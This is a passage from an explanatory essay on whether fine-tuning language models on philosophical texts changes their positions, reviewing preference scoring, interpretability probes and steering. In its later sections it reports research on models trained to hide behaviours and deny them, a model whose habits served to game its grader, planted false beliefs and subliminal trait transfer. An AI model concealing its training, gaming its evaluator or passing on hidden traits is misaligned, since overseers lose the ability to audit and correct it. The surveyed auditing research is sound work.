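where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n is called length normalisation. Without it, a longer answer would usually score worse merely because it contains more tokens, each of which lowers the total. The preference score for a question is the score of the pro-animal answer minus the score of the other one, and Brazilek and Dunn averaged it over the 50 questions.

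In an example with invented numbers, the pro-animal answer about eggs has 20 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −46.0, so its score is the average, −2.30. The other answer has 22 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −63.8, so its score is −2.90. The preference is the difference, 0.60. The table compares this model with two imaginary tuned versions of it.

| Invented example | Pro-animal answer | Other answer | Preference | Perplexity of the pro-animal answer |
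|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −2.30 | −2.90 | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| Has learned the words | −2.05 | −2.65 | 0.60 | 7.8 |
| Has moved towards the verdict | −2.20 | −3.05 | 0.85 | 9.0 |

Perplexity improves most in the model that has learned only the school's vocabulary. That model's preference score stays the same, because the vocabulary became more likely in both answers. The score rises only for the model that now leans further towards one verdict.

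A Stoic item of this kind could ask, "My sister was passed over for a promotion she deserved. Is her life worse for it?" The Stoic answer would be "She lost money and standing, but her character is unharmed, so her life is no worse." The rival answer would be "Her character is unharmed, but she lost money and standing, so her life is worse." Both answers state the same facts in the same plain words, and both make a concession before drawing a conclusion. They differ only in which fact decides the matter. A second version could use the school's own terms in both answers, with "virtue is the only good" set against "virtue is not the only good". A model that favoured the Stoic answer only in the second version would hold the position only when it is expressed in the school's vocabulary.

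### What the features did

The table shows the effect of each feature, which is the average preference score after training on passages with it minus the score after training on passages without it. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013* |
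| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative words ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Moral vocabulary, narrative, severe harm and present time strengthened the pro-animal preference in both models, while hedging and sensory detail weakened it. Brazilek and Dunn explain that the first group of features makes a position clear, whereas a hedged passage, or one that only describes the feel of cold steel or the sound of claws on a duct, mentions the animal but leaves the judgement open.

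The effects are differences between two tuned models, so they don't show where each model ended up. Before tuning, Llama's preference score was 0.774 and Mistral's was 0.594. A score of 0.774 means that the tokens of the pro-animal answer were on average about 2.2 times as probable as those of the other answer. Both untuned models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so tuning could change at most two of each model's verdicts in that direction.

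In the published figures, Llama scored below its untuned 0.774 in 16 of its 20 training conditions, including some in which the passages were sympathetic to animals. Emotion words, for example, have an effect of +0.171, but this is the difference between two scores below the untuned one: 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and 0.485 after training on passages without them. Llama's score rose in the other four conditions, which were moral vocabulary (0.891), evaluative words (0.863), severe harm (0.829) and passages without hedges (0.805).

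Brazilek and Dunn think that training on 100 short passages about one subject narrows a model and weakens a disposition it learned from a vast range of text. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found a related loss when a model that had been taught compassion for animals was trained further. An adapter trained on 100 passages about plumbing would show how much of the loss has nothing to do with animals.

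Mistral mostly stayed at or slightly above its untuned score, which raises a different problem. Comparing the tuned model only with the untuned one would credit any gain entirely to the moral vocabulary. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised Mistral's score from 0.594 to 0.753. Subtracting the published effect gives a score of about 0.680 for training on the matching neutral passages, which discuss protocols and contamination risks. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from text with no moral vocabulary.

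### How much weight the experiment bears

The design is better than most in this area because every tuned model is paired with a closely matched one, and the passages, test items and analysis code are public. But the results support only a narrow claim about how strongly two small base models prefer certain prepared sentences.

The five seeds change the randomness in training but not the passages or the questions. A low p-value therefore means that the same 100 passages would probably have the same effect again, not that another 100 passages with the same feature would. Certainty and hedging provide a rough check on whether effects hold across different passages, because they are nearly the same contrast in reverse. On Llama the two results agree, with effects of +0.192 for certainty and −0.142 for hedging. On Mistral the hedging effect is −0.095, but the certainty effect is almost zero.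 Llama also scored 0.805 after training on the unhedged passages and 0.688 after training on the certain ones, though both sets are assertive. That difference is larger than the effect of severe harm on the same model.

Several of the passages that strengthened the preference also take no position on how to treat animals. In the printed example for certainty, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped, while in the paired passage preliminary data suggest that one may be. Neither passage implies that anyone ought to free it. The printed example for evaluative words praises the rescuer's competence. It is hard to see how a model could learn a position by reading it in such passages.

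The wording of the test answers suggests another explanation. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be plain declarative sentences, while the others more often make a concession and then turn against it. In the three printed items, the pro-animal answer also has stronger words, such as "severe" and "highly", that the other answer lacks. A model tuned on flat statements may therefore come to favour the pro-animal answer for its style, and a model tuned on hedged text may come to favour the other. This flaw could most easily produce the result about hedging, which is the one that matters most for philosophy. The Stoic item above avoids the flaw by giving both answers the same syntax.

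Matching the words can also make an answer awkward. In an item on primate research, the second answer says medical benefits override a phase-out that it still calls "morally required", which few defenders of such research would write. The untuned models' preference may partly be for the less awkward sentence. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a check that would help. They too scored prepared answers by log-probability, but they also had each model write ten answers of its own to every question and ranked the prepared answers among them. The best prepared answer typically came fourth out of 15, so it was something the model might plausibly have written.

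Song and colleagues also compared these scores with models' own questionnaire answers. Two questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order (an average correlation of 0.74), but the ranking from log-probabilities agreed much less with the longer questionnaire (0.31). Scoring prepared answers therefore can't replace asking a model what it thinks, and Song and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure unconstrained behaviour either. Brazilek and Dunn's questions mention animal welfare explicitly. Whether a tuned model would bring it up when a user only wants an omelette recipe remains untested, though Brazilek and Dunn expect a model's views to reach most people through requests like this.

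### Stronger evidence from beliefs about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used the same kind of scoring with more controls. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy that a person's reactions to events stem from core beliefs such as "I am incapable". They trained ten chatbots on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from the belief that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or from the positive opposite of one of these beliefs. The reactions rarely named the belief.

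The test gave the model new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply with the highest length-normalised score as the model's choice. On types of question left out of training, such as why something happened or what the speaker would do, the model's choices matched the trained belief between 31 and 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce the pattern, and neither shared wording nor a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained it.

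The belief also showed in the models' behaviour. When Wu and colleagues asked factual questions that the models knew the answers to, the models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. The training text contained no factual questions, so these replies are an implied commitment.

Brazilek and Dunn's test also needs one of Wu and colleagues' controls, which weakened their result. For one model, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral opening that described no particular situation. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. The model had largely come to prefer certain sentences whatever the situation was. Someone who feels incapable may react to everything the same way, but a philosophical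 position is an answer to a question, so an experimenter should check that a Stoic-tuned model doesn't also prefer "so her life is no worse" as an answer about a sister who has taken up fraud.

### Schools that assert and schools that raise objections

Taken at face value, the animal-welfare results suggest that Stoic writings are well suited to shifting a model's position, partly because they state their conclusions outright. Epictetus also uses plain moral vocabulary and speaks to his listeners in the present about exile, torture and death. Seneca does much the same, but his letters also contain the kind of sensory detail that weakened the position in both models, such as a long description of the noise from a bath-house below his lodgings. A modern encyclopaedia entry on Stoic beliefs would probably shift a model less than either, even if it were more accurate.

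The Academic Sceptics of antiquity argued against certainty, so a model that hedged more after tuning on their writings might be adopting their position. The increase in hedging that De Bernardis found after tuning on old astronomy did not show the model adopting the astronomers' position, because Ptolemy was sure that the Earth stood still.

The Scholastics are a harder case because the same page contains two firm positions in one vocabulary. Aquinas opens with "It would seem that", but he argues an objection as firmly as his own reply, so the hedging result doesn't fit them well. Brazilek and Dunn tested no corpus of this kind.

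Wu and colleagues presented the same training sentences in four ways, and the belief spread most when the sentences were the model's own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 when the sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Attributing a view to another person weakened its influence but didn't remove it. If that holds for doctrine, a model trained on the *Summa* would absorb something from the objections as well as from the replies. When they replaced part of the training text with reactions written from a rival belief, the result was less specific to the intended belief than when they replaced the same amount with neutral text.

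In an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie report that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on extremist manifestos sometimes generated arguments that one of the manifestos had tried to refute.

Aquinas's fixed formulas might protect against this. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias stood for. One meaningless string came before every true statement, and another before every false one. When they then trained the model on new statements, it made slightly but consistently more use of those that began with the reliable string. The *Summa* has a similar regularity, since Aquinas often builds on what follows "I answer that" in later articles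 but contradicts most of the objections within a page or two. A model could learn to discount text labelled as an objection. Cutting the book into short passages for training, as most projects do, would remove this signal wherever a cut separates an objection from its label.

The *Summa* could also supply a matched test. Each article poses a yes-or-no question and argues both sides in the same terms, so an experimenter could write a sentence for each conclusion, using the same words and syntax, and compare the model's scores for the two. The experimenter would train one adapter on complete articles and another on the same amount of text taken only from Aquinas's answers. If firm assertion of a single view changes a model's position, the second adapter should favour his conclusions by a wider margin, including on questions he never discussed.

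## What changes inside a model trained on Marcus Aurelius

The tests described so far measure what a tuned model writes or the probability it gives to a prepared answer. In 2026 Arshavir Blackwell and John Holman looked inside a model instead. They trained a LoRA adapter for the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and compared the model's internal numbers before and after training.

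The corpus combined archaic English translations of Marcus, with lines such as "If thou canst but withdraw conceit and opinion", and modern commentary on the same book. Blackwell, in *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, argues that this separates style from content, because an internal change that shows up on the modern text can't come from "thou" and "canst". Blackwell found such a change and concluded that tuning had altered how the model represents the substance of Stoic philosophy, not just its style, but the measurements don't support a conclusion that strong.

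### Breaking a model's numbers into features

Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In this version of Llama, the list has about 3,000 entries. A single entry rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents far more concepts than the list has entries and spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that breaks these lists into more readable parts. It has a dictionary of features, each of which is a fixed pattern of about 3,000 numbers. For an activation x, it computes a strength f for each feature, and most of the strengths are zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the patterns d:

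x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the dictionary to keep the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², small while few features are active at once. Some of the resulting features match something a person can name, such as recipes or legal language.

Blackwell and Holman trained one autoencoder on the untuned model's activations and another on the tuned model's. They then gave the tuned model's activations to both and divided one error by the other:

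gap = (error of the untuned model's autoencoder) / (error of the tuned model's autoencoder).

If fine-tuning had not changed the activations, the gap would be about 1. At layer 22 of the model's 28 layers, it averaged 5.01, and it was present in all 779 test passages. Repeating this with four random seeds gave almost the same figure (standard deviation 0.078). The gap was 6.86 on the archaic passages and 4.35 on the modern commentary.

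However, the autoencoders were trained on very little data. Blackwell's newsletter *The Pattern Holds*, with figures corrected in March 2026, puts the Marcus dictionary at 6.5 features per training example, which implies only about 1,850 examples for 12,000 features. A dictionary larger than its training set can store examples almost whole. If the test passages closely resembled those examples, part of the fivefold gap may reflect memorisation by the tuned model's autoencoder. Swapping two autoencoders trained on the untuned model, but on different passages, would show how large a gap appears without any tuning.

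### Readable features that had little effect

To find which features had changed, Blackwell and Holman used a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds one model's activations. A crosscoder reads the activations of both the tuned and untuned models, computes a single set of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate dictionary. A feature is specific to the tuned model if its pattern is strong in that model's dictionary and close to zero in the other.

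Of the 286 features active at layer 22, 15 were specific to the tuned model. Blackwell and Holman guessed at their meaning with the logit lens, which lists the words each feature makes more likely. One feature's list included halves of contractions, such as "shouldn" and "isn", and the feature seemed to reflect the translators' habit of writing "do not" for "don't". Another feature's list included "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity".

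Blackwell and Holman then tested these features with activation patching, which involves running the model on a passage, running it again with some of its activations replaced, and measuring how much the predicted next words change. They set one feature at a time to zero, and only two of the 15 had a meaningful effect on the predictions. Removing the contraction feature changed almost nothing, although it was active on exactly the right passages.

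Removing features one at a time can understate their importance, because when two features carry the same information, the model can use one if the other is removed. But the result is a good reason to distrust a feature's label. A feature labelled "virtue" could be active on every Stoic passage while the model's next word depends on something else.

Layer 16 had six features specific to the tuned model. Three of them affected the output according to the talk, and four according to the newsletter. The newsletter's figures have been corrected, so four is the safer number, though a feature close to the cut-off could be counted either way. The strongest of the six made words such as "retire", "peace" and "unconquered" more likely. Marcus uses this vocabulary when he advises withdrawing into one's own mind.

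Blackwell attributes most of the change to the 271 features that the two models share, which tuning strengthened or weakened. None of the 15 features specific to one model was active on 78 per cent of the commentary passages, yet passages without them still had a gap of nearly five. Differences in the specific features explained about 35 per cent of the variation in the gap. Blackwell assigns the other 65 per cent to the shared features, but that remainder also includes noise and any other unmeasured factors.

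Fine-tuning weakened most of the shared features, including 70 per cent of those more active on archaic text, 64 per cent of the mixed ones and 82 per cent of those more active on modern text. Blackwell describes this as clearing away everything that isn't Marcus, which fits the conditioning view of fine-tuning. But if 5.01 is a plain average, the three gaps imply that only about a quarter of the test passages were archaic. If the training text had the same mixture, it is odd that the adapter weakened modern features most often.

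Blackwell and Holman could not interpret any shared feature on its own, so they sorted the shared features into groups that tend to be active together. At layer 16, a group of 81 features was most active on passages about death and impermanence. Removing the whole group changed the predictions by up to 1.449 on Blackwell's scale, compared with 0.207 for the strongest single feature specific to the tuned model. Removing 81 features would do more damage than removing one whatever their theme, so a comparison with 81 randomly chosen shared features would show how much of the effect depends on the theme.

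A smaller group of 11 features was most active on classic statements of Stoic doctrine, including the claim that virtue is the only good. This group comes closest to an internal sign that the model holds a position, but Blackwell does not report how it responds to a passage that denies the claim. Plutarch's attacks on the Stoics use the same words as the doctrine, so the features may respond to the vocabulary whether or not a passage agrees with it.

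### Steering a model with one feature

Standard crosscoders may also be the wrong instrument for a small adapter. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a crosscoder's training rewards it for rebuilding whatever is common in both models. Narrow tuning makes small, rare changes that hardly affect this error, so the crosscoder spends its features elsewhere. Their version adds a second error term for the difference between the two models' activations,

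‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_untuned) f‖²,

where a and b are the activations of the untuned and tuned models and each W is a dictionary. Only features set aside for differences may contribute to this term. They trained it on about 200 million tokens, and it found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models they tried. Standard crosscoders managed this in about four. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out as specific to either, so the method does not seem to invent differences.

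Kassem and colleagues confirmed each feature by steering, which means adding its pattern to the activations while the model writes. One of their models had learned from machine-written documents the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The untuned model disagreed when asked about this. It endorsed the claim when they added the feature and went back to disagreeing when they subtracted it.

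This is much better evidence about a position than a reconstruction gap is, because steering changed the model's answer to a direct question. It also suggests that the untuned model could already produce the claim and that tuning made it the likely answer. But the same steering made the model bring up oven temperatures in answer to questions unrelated to baking, so the feature may represent a whole kind of baking text that includes the 450°F claim. Another model in the study had learned to love cats. Steering the untuned model with that model's feature made it express affection for cats, dogs and elephants, a broader preference than the one in training.

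### Comparing Stoic text with advertising copy

The case for "substance" depends on the gap of 4.35 on modern commentary. But the adapter was trained on modern commentary, which has its own style. Blackwell's sample of it, "A reader can learn from this that", sounds formulaic. Even without the archaic English, that style could still explain the gap. A fairer comparison would use modern passages from outside the training corpus, some about Stoicism and some, in the same commentator's style, about a school Marcus opposed, such as the Epicureans.

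Blackwell and Holman next trained an adapter for the same model on 1,200 machine-written advertisements in 12 styles, from legal boilerplate to children's toys, and measured the gap on advertisements left out of training.

| Text | Gap at layer 22 |
|---|---|
| Marcus Aurelius, modern commentary | 4.35 |
| Marcus Aurelius, all passages | 5.01 |
| Marcus Aurelius, archaic translations | 6.86 |
| Advertisements, golden-age Hollywood style | 5.3 |
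| Advertisements, all styles (median) | 7.7 |
| Advertisements, whimsical children's style | 15.2 |

Advertisements for toys and jewellery, which teach no philosophy, changed the model's activations more than Marcus did, with a median of 6.4 against 5.20 at layer 16. Blackwell's explanation is that the gap grows with a text's distance from ordinary English, and that the model "organizes by form, not content". When features were grouped, copy for technology start-ups fell together with copy for children's toys, apparently because both use short declarative sentences. If that explanation is right for advertisements, there is little reason to count the gap on Stoic commentary as evidence of content. Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, also found on Google's Gemma-2-9B that autoencoders trained on an adapter's changes fit them better than ready-made ones, so a gap of this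 kind is not specific to philosophy.

Blackwell finds further evidence that the adapter responds to Marcus's subjects as well as to old grammar. Among the archaic passages, the gap varies about tenfold. The word "universe" appears in 16 per cent of those with the largest gaps and in none of those with the smallest, where general words such as "thoughts" and "simple" are more common. But a model can represent the universe as Marcus describes it, and predict his words about it, without adopting any of his positions.

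### Internal change and changed answers

Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, reports a larger comparison. Blackwell and Holman tuned Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on four corpora: the *Meditations*, Seneca's letters, product descriptions and Alpaca, a set of instructions with model answers. Every run used a rank-16 adapter and 50 training steps. They measured internal change with a similar gap, this time taking its peak value. For the change in output they used the KL divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities p and q,

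KL = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) ),

which is zero when the models make identical predictions. The results for the largest model were as follows.

| Training text | Internal change (peak gap) | Output change (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca | 39.8 | 1.41 |

Tuning on product descriptions changed the model's internals most but its predictions least. In the accompanying talk, *Fine Tuning Lora*, Blackwell says this model still had the same most likely next word as the untuned one 79 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the model tuned on Alpaca. With the *Meditations*, the internal gap grew with each size, from 12.5 to 29.3 to 77.1, but the model's predictions barely changed until the largest size.

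Blackwell emphasises that internal and output change have a rank correlation of −0.80 at 70 billion parameters. With only four corpora, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance one time in six. Establishing a general law would take many more corpora, but the product descriptions alone show that a model can change a lot internally while its answers stay mostly the same.

The larger comparison also complicates the idea that training changes a model more when the text is further from ordinary text. The untuned 70-billion-parameter model already predicted Marcus better than any of the other corpora, with a perplexity of 4.4 against 14.5 for the product descriptions. Yet the internal gap after training on Marcus was about twice the gap after Alpaca. Blackwell thinks the Stoic adapters build new features while the Alpaca adapter redirects old ones. That is hard to reconcile with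 the first study, in which the Marcus adapter mainly adjusted shared features, unless the larger models learn Marcus differently.

In both kinds of measurement, the gap shows how much fine-tuning changed the model's computation on a given text. It would be equally large whether the model had come to agree with Marcus or had only learned to write like him.

### The topic shows on unrelated text

A change that appears on Stoic commentary may also have nothing to do with reading about Stoicism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran tuned and untuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over each of the first five tokens:

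δ = average of (h_tuned − h_untuned).

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, a method that turns activations into words produced "Culinary". With δ added to its activations, a model trained to love cats mentioned "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

They then tested whether an AI agent could use this information to work out what a model had been trained on. Across 33 tuned models, an agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified at least the broad subject in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the first agent scored 4 or more out of 5 on only 30 per cent of the models, and the second on 1 per cent. The trace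 is therefore better evidence of the subject a model was trained on than of the claims it now produces about that subject.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training text is about baking, a model can lower its error by activating its representation of baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activations along δ with the untuned model's. The tuned model's predictions on the training documents got worse, while in two of three models predictions on ordinary text improved. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the trace, but it also weakened the smallest Llama model's learning of the planted facts.

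This matters for the Marcus adapter because all its training texts were about one book. If training added roughly the same constant to the activations on any text, the untuned model's autoencoder would reconstruct every passage badly, including the modern commentary. Blackwell and Holman could check this by measuring the gap on cooking recipes. A gap near 4 on recipes would mean most of the 4.35 was unrelated to philosophy. Mixing ordinary text into the corpus would also make an experiment on a philosophical school easier to interpret, provided the model still learned the school's positions.

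### Asking the model what it learned

A different approach is to get the tuned model to describe its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a single model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in every conversation or playing down fire risks. They then trained one further LoRA adapter on all the copies together, which makes a copy correctly describe its unusual behaviours when a user asks about them. The adapter should also make a new copy, one it wasn't trained with, describe what that copy learned.

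Researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that others had given hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to them. With the adapter, 50 of the models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next best method.

The adapter also often produces reports of behaviours the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without any special training, the reports tended to describe behaviours from the adapter's training examples. So if a Stoic-tuned model reported that it no longer counts poverty as a harm, researchers would need to ask the untuned model and a control model the same question and compare the answers.

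One of their test cases resembles the problem with philosophical schools. A model had learned 52 habits that all served one goal, scoring well with the program that graded its answers. The adapter got the model to report 16 of the habits but never the goal. A model tuned on Marcus might similarly report that it writes solemnly and often mentions death, but leave out the doctrine about virtue that connects these habits.

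Each of these models had learned a behaviour that someone deliberately planted. A position picked up from a philosopher's books would be a by-product of learning to predict them. That is closer to the case that Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and gave each one 1,523 harmful requests. For each of 13 categories of harm, they scored the model's compliance from 1 to 5 and subtracted the untuned model's average score. They then trained an adapter to make a tuned model say whether it had become safer or riskier than the original. The adapter also worked on models and categories left out of its training.

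Researchers could use the same method to train models to report shifts in their philosophical positions, but they would need dozens of models tuned on different schools, with known changes in their views. Yoshida and colleagues first had to measure the behaviour of 213 models. They also found that the original weights in the late layers mainly determined the final judgement of "safer" or "riskier", even in an improved version that reads the fine-tuning changes separately. A model's report may therefore partly reflect what fine-tuning usually does rather than how that model changed.

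A model's report of its own positions, even if accurate, is only a stated commitment. It would help an experimenter find positions they hadn't thought to ask about, but they would still have to test whether the model's choices agree with it.

### What an internal test of a position would need

A test of the model's internals has to distinguish a philosophical position from its topic. Dasdan and colleagues, who studied Llama's answers to moral dilemmas, point out that a model can write about ethics in a balanced and articulate way while the highest-scoring descriptions of its internal features name only the topic. They add that a researcher would have to intervene on features to find out which ones influence a verdict.

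The prepared answers in Brazilek and Dunn's animal-welfare test would provide something to measure when intervening. Blackwell and Holman's patching recorded changes in the next words of passages about Marcus, where vocabulary counts for a great deal. They could instead record the model's preference between two answers in the same words, one saying that lost savings are no harm and the other that they are. The effect of a group of features would be

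effect = P(tuned) − P(tuned, with those features returned to their untuned strength),

where P is the preference for the Stoic answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untuned model has a preference of 0.10 and the tuned model 0.60. If returning 50 features to their old strength brings the preference down to 0.20, those features carry four fifths of the shift. Returning 50 random features should leave it near 0.60. In their work on Alpaca, Blackwell and Holman used controls of this kind. Resetting the features that the crosscoder had identified partly undid the change in output, while resetting random features or adding noise of the same size did not. They have not published a similar test for Marcus.

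The features should also be active whenever a passage asserts that virtue is the only good, whether in archaic or modern English, and much less active when a passage by Plutarch denies it in nearly the same terms. If an adapter trained only on Marcus changed how the model handles Stoic doctrine, the features responsible should also affect how it handles Seneca's letters, which are written in a very different style. An adapter trained on Epicurean texts should not produce these features.

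The last step would be Kassem and colleagues' steering test. The experimenter would add the features to the untuned model and ask it in plain English whether the rich fraudster or the honest bankrupt trader is better off. If the steered model says that lost savings are no harm but still ranks the fraudster higher, the features control that claim about savings but not the principle behind it. If the model starts to write "thou" without changing its verdict, the features control its style.

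## When training text states no position: Trump's style and old bird names

A Stoic treatise has both a style and a doctrine, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model fine-tuned on it has learned. Some researchers have instead trained a model on text that has a distinctive style but takes no position on the questions they later ask. If the model's answers to those questions still change, it may have inferred the views of the kind of person who writes that way.

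This matters for philosophical schools because fine-tuning readily changes a model's style. If a change in style also changes a model's positions, a model tuned on Stoic writings could acquire views from their style rather than their arguments, and the Stoics might not have held those views.

### Evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

In January 2026 a researcher published an experiment of this kind from a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The model then rated the politics of each result on a five-step scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

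The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a more capable OpenAI model, on the rewritten excerpts and gave it the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. The tuned model's answers, and its written explanations of them, were significantly more authoritarian than the untuned model's. A model trained on an equal mixture of rewritten excerpts and Wallace's own words also became more authoritarian, but less so.

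Each model took the test ten times, which shows how much one model's answers vary but not whether a second model, trained on the same excerpts with a different seed, would have shifted as much.

The neutrality rating is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the excerpts, so it could have missed its own slant. A politically neutral text can also still convey an attitude. A hypothetical excerpt that called critics of natural selection losers would take no political side, but it would express contempt for opponents and complete certainty. In Brazilek and Dunn's work on animal welfare, an assertive tone seemed to shift a small model's preferences by itself.

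### Did the rewriting model pass on its own traits?

A reader of the Trump experiment asked how it differed from subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait of the "teacher" model that wrote its training data, even though the data contains no mention of the trait.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, showed that this can happen through paraphrase. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed any that mentioned the animal. They tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases, and a control copy on paraphrases by a model with no favourite animal.

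Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin as their favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than the control did. The gain was 11 points for eagles and under 3 for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, its students still gained 18 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced transfer through paraphrase in Llama 3.1 8B, with a preference for tigers.

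A model told to write like Trump is in much the same situation as a model told to love dolphins. Besides the obvious style, GPT-4o-mini may have passed on a Trump-like outlook through word choices that no reader would notice. Its default politics are a less likely source of that outlook, because untuned chatbots usually score left of centre on political questionnaires.

The effect is usually much weaker when the teacher and the student are different models, as they were in the Trump experiment. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million sequences of numbers. A student built on the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, compared with a few per cent for a student built on Llama.

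In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of such trials on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35 points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in different orders, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few of those students gained far more, up to 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two teams that passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, which can convey more than numbers can.

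GPT-4o-mini could therefore have passed on a hidden trait, but the visible style could also explain the result. Two more versions of Wallace's excerpts would help separate these explanations. For one, GPT-4o-mini would be told to think like Trump but write plain prose. For the other, a model from a different company would write in Trump's style. If only the second version made GPT-4.1 more authoritarian, the visible style would be the more likely cause.

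### How far to trust the political compass

The political compass test has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". Respondents rate each one on a range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A website then uses an unpublished formula to combine the answers into an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that most researchers who give language models the Political Compass Test force them to pick one of its multiple-choice answers. Models gave different answers when they weren't forced to pick, when they were forced in a different way, when the statements were reworded, and when they could reply in their own words.

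Fine-tuning can shift a model's political test scores even when the training text is not political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small chatbots on eight datasets, four with political text and four without, and ran the test 2,693 times. Four models, four datasets and two scores gave 32 comparisons between tuned and untuned models for each kind of text. Political text changed the score significantly in 24 comparisons, and neutral text in 26.

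These counts ignore the size and direction of the changes, so political text may still have a distinctive effect. But one should expect a significant change from the untuned model after tuning on almost anything. The Trump experiment therefore needs a comparison with a model tuned on GPT-4o-mini's plain-English rewrites of the same excerpts.

Trump's emphatic manner may also affect the score directly. Agreeing with the statement about one's country counts as authoritarian, so a model that had only learned to agree more strongly would score as more authoritarian on that item. Also testing the model on the opposite of each statement would reveal this, because a model with settled views should reverse its answers.

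The test is also limited because its makers designed it mainly for Western politics and it covers few current issues, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). Its secret formula is a smaller obstacle, since the paper reconstructs it almost exactly.

The best defence of the test is that forced choices allow a consistent comparison of millions of answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this argument, while accepting that forced choices miss much of what a model would say. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because Kamal and colleagues found the same instability on a second questionnaire.

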